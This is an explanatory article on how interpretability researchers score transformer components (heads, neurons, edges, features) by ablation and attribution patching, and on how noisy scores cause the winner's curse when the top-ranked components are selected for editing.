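# Choosing which model components to edit or ablate from noisy importance scores, and the winner's curse

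## Scoring a model's components and choosing a few to change

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its output. In much of this work, researchers take a behaviour, such as solving arithmetic problems, score every part of the model for how much it matters to that behaviour, and then edit or switch off the few parts with the highest scores. The scores are averages over a sample of prompts, so they contain error, and a part can score highly because it matters or because the error happened to raise its score. As a result, parts chosen for their high scores tend to matter less than their scores suggest, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Most of the theory and remedies come from statistics, not from experiments on neural networks.

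### The parts of a model

Most of the models are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from that list and adds its output back to it, and the final list determines a score for every possible next token. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a layer has many heads side by side. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token's numbers separately. A neuron is a single unit in an MLP layer and outputs one number per token. An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input.

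Any of these units may do more than one job. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers therefore also train sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations (the numbers it produces on a given prompt) as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of them active at once. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one thing. It is still unclear whether features are the better unit. On the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), using features worked no better than using plain neurons for locating the variables a task depends on.

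A "component" here is any part of a model that one can change separately, such as a head, a neuron, an MLP layer, an edge or a feature. The counts vary enormously. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), on the order of 10,000 edges. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating the same neuron at two tokens as two components.

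### Ablation and activation patching

The oldest way to test whether a component matters is to ablate it, which means setting its output to a fixed value and running the rest of the network as before. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, but this value is arbitrary, since later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies between prompts and keeps the constant part.

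Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on a contrasting prompt, so that only the difference between the two prompts is at stake. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this pair:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (the right continuation is "Mary")
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (the right continuation is "John")

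Both sentences are in English, call for a name, and contain the same two names. They differ only in who is giving. The outcome is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. On sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

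Testing one head takes two prompts and three forward passes, a count also given in *PatchLens* (2026), an account of the method for non-experts. A forward pass is one complete run of the model on an input. One pass runs the model on the second prompt and stores the head's output. Another runs it on the first prompt and records the logit difference, say 3.5. The last runs the first prompt again, but replaces that head's output with the stored one and recomputes everything downstream. If the logit difference falls to 2.9, the head's effect on this pair is 0.6. A head that favours the wrong name has a negative effect, because replacing its output raises the difference.

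Heads in real models can have effects of either sign. Wang and colleagues used a variant called path patching, which measures only a head's direct effect, the part that does not travel through other heads. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them raised the logit difference and two lowered it.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference as the outcome because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, and because components contribute to it roughly additively. Contributions to a probability don't add up this way, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy hides any contribution too small to change the answer. However, a patch that damages the model in general can also push the logit difference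 toward zero and be mistaken for a specific effect.

The direction of patching also affects the score. The example above patches from the contrasting prompt into the original one, which tests whether the head's normal output is necessary. Patching the other way tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the original answer. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can supply the name alone, overwriting one changes nothing because the other still supplies it, so both score near zero even though the model depends on the pair. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one changes nothing. Wang and colleagues found a case of the first kind in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are ablated. A low score is therefore weaker evidence about a head's importance than a high one, even without sampling error.

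### A cheaper approximation

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every component on every prompt pair. Patching 144 heads on 100 prompt pairs takes 14,400 passes, which is little computation for a small model. Patching every neuron in Chinchilla takes 2.7 billion passes for a single pair.

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a piece of calculus. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation is the rate at which the difference would change if one nudged that activation slightly. Multiply this rate by the amount by which patching would actually change the activation, and the product estimates the effect. With a for the component's output on the original prompt, a′ for its output on the contrasting prompt, and m for the logit difference, the estimate is

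effect ≈ (a − a′) · ∇ₐm

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up. If one entry of the head's output is 0.5 higher on the original prompt than on the contrasting one, and the gradient there is 0.2, that entry adds 0.1 to the estimated effect.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains these networks, makes attribution patching fast because it computes the gradients for all activations at once. Two forward passes supply every a and a′, one backward pass supplies every gradient, and the rest is multiplication. Nanda roughly estimates that attribution patching takes 30,000 times less compute than testing each head of GPT-2 XL at each token of a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 heads, so testing them individually takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward pass requires about as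 much compute as two forward passes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same formula to edges, averaged over a set of prompt pairs.

The formula is inexact because it treats the network as linear between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the approximation error as the exact effect minus the gradient estimate. This error adds to any error from the choice of prompts. Nanda therefore presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses and suggests checking the top-ranked components with real patching. Kramár and colleagues do this systematically, going down the list in order of estimated effect size and patching each component exactly. This removes components whose estimates were too high, but it misses any important component whose estimate was so low that the check never reached it.

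### Score, rank, keep the top few

The routine that raises the statistical problem has five steps:

1. Score all N components on each of n prompts, by ablation, patching or attribution patching, and average over the prompts.
2. Rank the components by average score.
3. Keep the top k.
4. Ablate or edit those k.
5. Report the effect.

Scoring and selection methods vary. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, rank edges by the absolute value of the average score, so edges that work against the behaviour can also be selected. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each prompt pair before averaging, so positive and negative estimates don't cancel. Some researchers keep every component that scores above a threshold, which lets k vary. The aim is often to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to carry out the behaviour.

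In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They scored heads by the fall in accuracy on 100 of these problems. When they zeroed each of the 1,024 heads in turn and then removed the five highest-scoring heads together, GSM8K accuracy fell by 47.9 percentage points. They also developed a search that zeroes random groups of heads and estimates each head's share of the fall by regression, which took 100 evaluations of the model instead of 1,024. Removing the five heads it found lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 points on average, and lowered the average over four general benchmarks by about 1 point.

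Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for heads whose removal improves a model. They scored heads on one set of examples, chose at most three to remove, and measured the result on separate examples. This raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 70.4% to 83.5%.

In both studies k is tiny compared with N. One good reason to keep k small is to limit side effects. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early attempt to make a model's answers more truthful by shifting the outputs of certain heads, changes only the top-ranked heads in order to be "minimally invasive". Bair and colleagues found a single head in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered the general benchmarks by 38 points, and they had to filter out such heads. Each component added to the list increases the chance of including one.

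A short list also makes a better explanation. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described for the John-and-Mary task has only 26 heads, yet they needed a long paper to explain what each group of heads does. A short list is easier to check, too. Nguyen and colleagues narrowed the field to ten heads and tested every combination of up to three, 175 in all. Llama-3.2-3B, another model they studied, has 672 heads, which form about 50 million combinations of exactly three.

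A longer list may also add little. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which scores heads for retrieving information from a text, finds the same pattern in six models, with a few heads scoring high and most scoring near zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads account for a 35-point fall on GSM8K. Bair and colleagues removed five anyway, partly to allow for noise in the measurement, a sensible precaution which suggests that they did not fully trust the ranking.

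### True effects, estimates and three different questions

A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Its true effect, θ, is the average over all prompts of the kind under study. Researchers cannot run all of them, so they estimate θ with θ̂, the average over the n prompts they have. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) describe the search for circuits as estimating each component's unknown population average from a sample, then selecting components using those estimates. They add that researchers seldom report any uncertainty with the result.

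The usual measure of that uncertainty is the standard error, s, which is the typical size of the sampling error in θ̂. If the effects on single prompts have standard deviation σ, then s = σ/√n. A head whose effect has a standard deviation of 1 logit has a standard error of 0.1 after 100 independent prompts, and 0.05 after 400. θ depends on the family of prompts, the intervention and the outcome measure, so a head has no single true importance. Also, s measures only the error from sampling prompts. The approximation error of attribution patching does not average out as n grows, unless it changes sign from prompt to prompt.

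Take three heads with invented numbers, and suppose that only one of them is to be ablated.

| Head | True effect θ | Estimate θ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Someone choosing by the estimates would pick head B, although A's true effect is slightly larger. B's estimated effect is 0.58 and its true effect is 0.45, so a report that repeats the estimate overstates the effect by 0.13. Regret is the true effect lost by intervening on the chosen components instead of the best ones. Here it is only 0.05, the difference between the true effects of A and B.

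People often confuse these questions, but answering one may not help answer another. Cutting all three estimates by a fifth brings B's down to 0.46, very close to its true value, but B still ranks first and the regret is still 0.05. Measuring B again on new prompts would correct its reported effect but would not show that A was better. A method could also pick the right head every time and still overestimate its effect.

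The frequency of this mix-up between A and B depends on the standard error relative to the gap between them. If both have a standard error of 0.1, with independent and normally distributed errors, B outscores A in about 36% of samples. Using four times as many prompts would lower that to about 24%.

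## Where the error in attribution scores comes from, and how large it is

Attribution scores contain sampling error, from using a limited number of prompts, and approximation error, from using a gradient instead of actual patching. The true effect also depends on choices such as the contrasting prompt and the ablation value, so two careful researchers can measure different effects.

For a single prompt i, let xᵢ be the exact effect of patching a component, gᵢ the gradient estimate, and eᵢ = xᵢ − gᵢ the approximation error. With a bar for the average over n prompts, the error in the final score is

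ḡ − θ = (x̄ − θ) − ē

The part in brackets is sampling error, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The last term, ē, converges to the average approximation error over all prompts of that kind, which is usually not zero. With exact patching, ē is zero.

### Spread across prompts and error in the average

To measure how much exact effects vary across prompts, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. They used the John-and-Mary task and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. For gradient estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation was smaller in absolute terms but often exceeded the mean, because the estimates themselves were also smaller.

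Méloux and colleagues describe this as a signal-to-noise ratio that is often below 1. That is true of a single prompt, but researchers rank components by averages, and the average is much more precise. For independent prompts, its standard error is as follows, in percent of the mean effect:

| Standard deviation across prompts | 25 prompts | 100 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the mean | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
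| 100% of the mean | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 200% of the mean | 40% | 20% | 10% |

If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. The average is then ten standard errors from zero, so the edge almost certainly matters.

Edges with similar effects are harder to rank. Suppose two edges have true mean effects of 0.10 and 0.09, each with a standard deviation across prompts equal to its mean, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. After 100 prompts, the weaker edge has the higher average score about 23% of the time. Méloux and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, because they treat the three inputs of each head separately, and their circuits typically contain a few dozen edges at most. Many edges probably lie close to the cutoff, where small errors determine which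 ones are included in the circuit.

### How much the selected set changes

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples of prompts when only one sample is available. One draws n prompts at random with replacement from the n available, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all, and then runs the whole analysis on the new list. After many repetitions, the spread of the results approximates the spread one would get from fresh samples.

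Méloux and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 contain 25 different edges between them, so their index is 15/25 = 0.6. The index ranges from 0 for circuits that share no edges to 1 for identical circuits.

The researchers made 100 bootstrap resamples for each combination of model and task. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks included a third one, subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They found the circuits with EAP-IG, a refinement of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges, which is more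 overlap than the index first suggests.

The values behind this average range from 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama model on Greater-Than to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where the circuit has only one edge. Without that trivial case, the mean falls to about 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only the one-edge circuit reaches it.

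Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped more, with a mean index of 0.790. The reason is unclear, because these circuits were also much more accurate in some cases. On the John-and-Mary task, circuits for the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but only 15% with new datasets. The two experiments therefore probably differed in more than how the prompts were sampled, and the bootstrap figure of 0.561 may overstate the instability that fresh data would cause.

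Wu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of instability, which are separate phenomena and do not add up to a total:

- **Resampling variance:** the circuit changes with a new sample from the same distribution.
- **Rephrasing variance:** the circuit changes when the same task is worded differently.
- **Sample-wise variance:** a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well on average does so badly on some individual prompts.

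They consider the sample-wise kind mostly harmless. Their measure of circuit error divides the circuit's error on each prompt by the size of the full model's behaviour on that prompt, so even a tiny error gives a huge value when the behaviour is close to zero.

CEAP, a new scoring method, reduces resampling variance. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the contrasting prompt to the original one in small steps and computes a gradient at each step. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step and adds up the products. This sum is called conductance. Suppose an activation rises by 0.1 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × 1 = 1, although most of the change happened where it had no influence on the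 output. CEAP gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2.

Wu and colleagues tested this on four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each model, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each sample. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and the two methods used about the same amount of compute. A better gradient formula can make scores more stable because part of the approximation error varies from prompt to prompt and adds to the spread. That would also explain why Méloux and colleagues saw more relative variation in gradient estimates than in exact effects.

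### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits with little overlap can still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which part of a sequence repeats and the model has to predict the token that came next the first time. They built the sequences from tokens in four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and repeated each condition three times with fresh data. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges by actually patching them and removes those that barely affect the output, so gradient error did not affect the results.

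In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had a mean Jaccard index of 0.366. Circuits from the same band had an index of 0.385, so most of the disagreement appeared even when only the sample changed. Across the five models, the gap between the same-band and cross-band indices was only 0.013 to 0.032.

The circuits still functioned similarly. Edges selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band, and edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the four larger models. The same procedure could also detect real differences. It found circuits that differed in both structure and function when Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules.

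An unstable list may therefore matter little to someone choosing what to edit, because picking the wrong edge does little harm if the edges that swap places near the cutoff contribute about equally. The instability is a bigger problem for someone who wants to claim that a particular edge is special. Makou and colleagues tested whole circuits on a copying task, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, so their result does not guarantee that single edits are interchangeable.

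### Error that more prompts do not remove

The largest term missing from the linear formula for attribution patching is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, or how the gradient changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* traces most of this curvature to the layers after the patched component. The component's own curvature was almost uncorrelated with it, so looking at the component alone will not show which estimates are wrong.

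The same paper compares gradient estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution because its estimate was too low by a factor of 4.4, so a researcher keeping the top 20 by attribution would have missed it.

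Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that such errors tend to recur from prompt to prompt instead of averaging out. They averaged the errors in attention-head scores over 100 prompts for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the remaining error had the same sign across heads, and the absolute value of the summed errors was 81% to 96% of the sum of their absolute values.

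Researchers can measure and subtract an error that recurs. On a task of completing factual statements, Zhang and colleagues measured some effects exactly on 50 prompts and used them to correct the average scores on 100 other prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79%. But on the John-and-Mary task, the same correction increased the error by 52% in one model. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the gradient estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

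Adding prompts soon stops helping when the scores contain an error that recurs across prompts. Suppose this error is 20% of a component's effect and the standard deviation across prompts equals the mean. The typical total error is then √(10² + 20²), or about 22% of the effect, with 100 prompts and still about 21% with 400. Beyond that point, checking the estimate with exact patching is a much better use of computation.

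### Changing the settings changes the target

Even exact patching measures a component's importance only under a particular intervention. Méloux and colleagues found circuits for the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct under seven settings and compared each with the median circuit. One setting both combined scores by their median instead of their sum and replaced activations with those from a contrasting prompt instead of an average. Its circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit.

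That circuit had 10 edges and the median circuit had 28, and they shared 3 of the 35 edges found in either circuit. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so, as in the copying experiment, very different sets of edges matched the model about equally well.

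Méloux and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small when they varied the sampling, scoring, intervention and pruning together. Across 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task, 464 edges appeared at least once, but only 7 were in more than 80% of the circuits.

Some of the error in attribution scores comes from settings that are chosen at random. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), an activation-patching experiment on 42 components, randomly paired each original prompt with a contrasting one. Four different pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 statistically significant components, and only 14 were significant in all four. Most of the unstable ones were individual heads with tiny effects. Averaging over several pairings would reduce this error, but it would not settle whether to use zero ablation or patching, because the two methods measure different things.

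Mistakes in the code can matter even more. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of zeroing a head. The naive one zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads, so it does not isolate the intended head. The effects measured in the two ways had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. With the correct version, the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on two separate sets of prompts. This suggests that sampling error was small, but a faulty intervention could produce equally stable rankings.

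### Errors shared between components and between prompts

Researchers usually score all components on the same prompts, so the sampling errors are not independent. Wu and colleagues found that important edges contribute more on prompts where the model shows the behaviour strongly, while unimportant edges change little. So a sample that happens to contain many such prompts will raise the scores of all the important edges together.

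This can make the ranking more reliable. If the errors of two components have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between their scores is

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B

In the earlier example, heads A and B each had a standard error of 0.1. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers the share of samples in which B outscores A from 36% to 31%, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 13%. But the standard error of the sum of their scores rises from 0.14 with independent errors to about 0.19 with a correlation of 0.9, because the errors cancel less. A shared error can therefore leave the order intact and still exaggerate the importance of the group.

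Prompts are often not independent either. Researchers typically generate them by filling names and objects into a few sentence templates, and the template can affect which components matter. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found something similar for addition in Gemma-2-2b, where the edge rankings fell into about five families depending on how many digits the two numbers had. Méloux and colleagues saw less change from paraphrasing, with a mean overlap of 0.799, perhaps because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets.

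To see what templates do to the standard error, split the variance of a component's effect into a part τ² that differs between templates and a part ω² that differs between prompts from the same template. With T templates and m prompts from each, the squared standard error is

s² = τ²/T + ω²/(T·m)

Suppose the total variance is 1, a fifth of it comes from the template, and 100 prompts are split evenly among 5 templates. Then s² = 0.2/5 + 0.8/100 = 0.048, so the standard error is 0.22, more than twice the 0.1 that the usual formula gives. These 100 prompts give about the same precision as 21 independent ones. Generating 10,000 prompts from the same 5 templates would only lower the standard error to 0.20, while using 100 prompts from 100 different templates would lower it to 0.1.

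Differences between the 5 templates are a source of error only if the conclusion is meant to hold for other wordings. Otherwise, they are part of the true effect. When the claim is broader, a bootstrap that resamples single prompts misses most of the error, because every resample contains the same few templates. Resampling whole templates would include it, but the estimate would be rough with only 5 of them.

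## Why the top-ranked components look more important than they are

If researchers choose a head in advance and score it on many fresh samples of prompts, the scores that are too high balance those that are too low. But if they look only at the heads with the highest scores, those scores will tend to be too high, because a head is more likely to reach the top when its sampling error is positive. This happens even if every score is unbiased.

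### When every component matters equally

Suppose that N components have exactly the same true effect. Each score is that effect plus an error, so the ranking of the components is just a ranking of their errors. If the errors are independent and normal with standard error s, the top score exceeds the true effect by s·κ on average, where κ is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution:

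| Number of components | 3 | 10 | 144 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.63 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any effect and each score had a standard error of 0.1 logits, the top head would still appear to have an effect of about 0.26 logits. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises κ by only 0.6. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) approximates κ by √(2 ln N), which grows at about the right rate but is somewhat too large (3.72 for 1,000 candidates). Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error s, and therefore the excess.

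Scores based on accuracy can be very noisy. Bair and colleagues' test covered 1,024 heads and 100 problems. If removing a typical head in a test of that size changes whether the answer is right on about 10 problems, as often for better as for worse, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.10/100), or 3.2 percentage points. The top head would then appear to be worth about 10 points even if no head mattered. That figure would be lower if the same borderline problems flipped for many heads, because the errors would be correlated. The 35-point fall that Bair and colleagues measured for two heads is far beyond this range, but a score of 5 points would be very weak evidence that a head matters.

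### When true effects differ

Components differ in their true effects, so a high score partly reflects a real difference. To calculate how much, we can assume that the true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ and that the errors are normal with standard error s.

Suppose s = τ and a component scores 3τ. Its true effect could be 2.5τ with an error of +0.5τ, or 3.5τ with an error of −0.5τ. The two errors are equally likely, but true effects near 2.5τ are about 20 times as common as those near 3.5τ. Most components that score 3τ therefore have positive errors.

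For a given score θ̂, the probability density of the true effect θ is proportional to

exp(−θ²/2τ²) · exp(−(θ̂ − θ)²/2s²)

The first factor measures how common a true effect of size θ is, and the second how likely the error is that would turn it into θ̂. Multiplying the two and completing the square gives another normal distribution, with mean

E[θ | θ̂] = θ̂ · τ²/(τ² + s²)

and variance τ²s²/(τ² + s²). The scores have a total variance of τ² + s², so the fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) is the share of that variance that comes from real differences between components. With s = τ, the true effect is on average half the score. The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to shrink each score by this fraction.

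Scores can be unbiased and still overstate the effects of the top-ranked components. Unbiased means that the scores of components with the same true effect average out to that effect. If we instead group components by score, their true effects are on average closer to zero than the score. *A Recipe for Disappointment* (Simpson, 2022) shows both averages with simulated trials of teaching methods, where the true effects have a spread of 0.5 and the estimates have a standard error of 0.25. Trials with a true effect of 0.6 have an average estimate of 0.6, but trials with an estimate of 0.6 have an average true effect of only 0.48, and about 1.5% of them have a negative true effect.

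In this model, once a component's own score is known, the other scores provide no further information about its true effect. The formula therefore applies unchanged to the top-ranked components.

### 1,000 components, ten chosen

Suppose researchers score 1,000 components and keep the top ten. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean (2.65 for exactly 1,000 draws), so the ten components with the largest true effects have an average effect of about 2.67τ.

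If s = τ, the scores have a standard deviation of √2·τ, or about 1.41τ, so the ten highest scores average 3.77τ. The true effects of those ten components average half that, 1.88τ. Only about three of them are among the ten with the largest true effects.

With four times as many prompts, s falls to τ/2. The ten highest scores average 2.98τ. The fraction rises to 0.8, so the true effects of the ten chosen components average 2.38τ. About five of these components are among the ten with the largest true effects. Adding prompts should therefore lower the reported effect while improving the selection.

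Three different quantities describe what goes wrong here. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, define them for experiments in which a company tests two versions of something and adopts the better one, and they carry over directly to averages over ten chosen components:

- **The selective winner's curse** is the apparent effect of the chosen components minus their own true effect.
- **The global winner's curse** is the apparent effect of the chosen components minus the true effect of the best ones.
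- **Regret**, as before, is the true effect of the best components minus that of the chosen ones.

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the apparent effect and leaves the regret. In the example with s = τ, this gives 1.88τ − 1.10τ = 0.78τ. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, with all effects in units of τ and small discrepancies due to rounding:

| Standard error | Apparent effect | True effect of chosen ten | Selective curse | Global curse | Regret |
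|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2τ | 5.96 | 1.19 | 4.77 | 3.29 | 1.47 |
| τ | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| τ/2 | 2.98 | 2.38 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| τ/4 | 2.75 | 2.59 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A single reported number cannot be accurate for both the chosen components and the best ones unless the regret is zero. When s = τ, an estimate corrected to 1.88τ would be right for the ten chosen components but 0.78τ too low for the best ten. Someone about to ablate the chosen ten needs an estimate for those ten, while someone asking how concentrated a behaviour is in the model needs one for the best ten. Berman and colleagues find that no single correction is best for all purposes.

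Near-ties also affect the overstatement and the regret differently. For a choice between two options whose true effects differ by Δ, Berman and colleagues give the expected regret as Δ times the probability of choosing the worse one. For heads A and B from the earlier example, this is 0.05 × 0.36, or 0.018 logits. The expected overstatement of the winner is about 0.053 logits, three times as much. An exact tie would give the largest overstatement and no regret. Expected regret is highest when the gap is about one standard error, where it is still only about a quarter of a standard error.

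### What makes the curse worse or milder

The ratio of s to τ matters most, and it varies widely between applications. Many of the edges that Méloux and colleagues patched exactly would have standard errors of only about 5% of their effects after 100 prompts, so the winner's curse would be small. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts through repeated experiments, estimates a spread of 1.88% between the true effects of competing prompts (τ) and an average standard error of 3.05% (s). With these figures, the formula implies that only about 28% of a typical winner's lead over the average would be real.

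Only errors that differ between components can change the ranking, whatever their source. If a gradient approximation overestimates a head's importance on every prompt, it raises that head's rank, just as sampling error can. Scoring the head again with the same approximation would repeat the error.

More candidates increase the overstatement, but they also provide better components to choose from. With s = τ, the top ten of 100 components appear to average 2.48τ but truly average 1.24τ. The top ten of 10,000 appear to average 4.76τ but truly average 2.38τ, so both the overstatement and the true effect nearly double. Adding candidates increases the overstatement without any benefit only when the new ones have no chance of being good.

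Unequal noise is worse than equal noise because it also distorts the ranking. Suppose two components both score 3τ, one with a standard error of τ/2 and the other with a standard error of 2τ. By the formula, the expected true effect is 2.4τ for the first and only 0.6τ for the second, yet the two would be tied in a simple ranking. The noisiest components are also the most likely to get extreme scores.

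In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated this with 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half of the estimates had errors four times as large as the rest. The top estimate in the noisy half was higher than the top estimate in the precise half 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Picking the highest estimate from the precise half saved nearly twice as many simulated lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

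Rarely active features are a likely example among model components. A feature that adds 1 logit on 2% of prompts has an average effect of 0.02, with a standard error of 0.014 after 100 prompts, while a feature that adds 0.02 logits on every prompt has the same average effect and no sampling error. Among 1,000 rare features, about 50 would happen to be active on at least 5 of the 100 prompts and score at least 0.05, while every steady feature would score exactly 0.02. The top of the list would consist entirely of rare features, although they are no more important than the steady ones.

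An error that all components share does less damage because it leaves their ranking unchanged, so it doesn't affect which ones are selected. If s = τ and half of the error variance is shared, the average selective curse in the example falls from 1.88τ to about 1.09τ.

Large gaps between true effects also weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values, estimated with a standard error of 1. The figures they first published for the overstatement were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, and the following ones come from the correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007:

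| Spacing between true values | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement of the winner | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Chance that the winner is the best option | 33% | 73% | 92% | 98% |

The scores of the top components can therefore be almost free of the winner's curse when a few components have very large effects. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 components have a true effect of 8 standard errors and the rest have none. The highest score among the other 990 will be about 3.2 standard errors, so the right ten will rank highest practically every time, with almost no overstatement. The formula for normally distributed effects would be badly wrong here. The true effects have a variance of about 0.63s², so the formula would shrink a score of 8 standard errors to about 3.1.

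Such lopsided distributions seem realistic for attention heads, given the pattern in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. But this protection covers only the components with large true effects. If just 3 of the 1,000 have a true effect of 8 standard errors and a researcher still keeps ten, the other seven make the list by luck alone. Those seven have no effect but will score about 2.8 standard errors on average. When k is fixed, scores lower on the list should therefore overstate the true effects most.

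### Wrong signs and the bottom of the list

Researchers who rank components by the absolute value of the score can also get the direction of an effect wrong. If all true effects are zero, a component that seems to support a behaviour in one sample is as likely as not to seem to oppose it in the next. Wrong signs are rarer in the normal model. Among the top ten of 1,000 components by absolute value, about 0.3% have the wrong sign when s = τ, and about 8% when s = 2τ. A wrong sign can matter more than a wrong size, since strengthening a head that works against a behaviour would weaken that behaviour.

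Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each effect before averaging, so their score measures how strongly a component acts on individual prompts, in either direction. If a component's effects on single prompts are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average absolute effect is about 0.8σ and does not shrink toward zero with more prompts. A high score is therefore no evidence that ablating the component would change the average.

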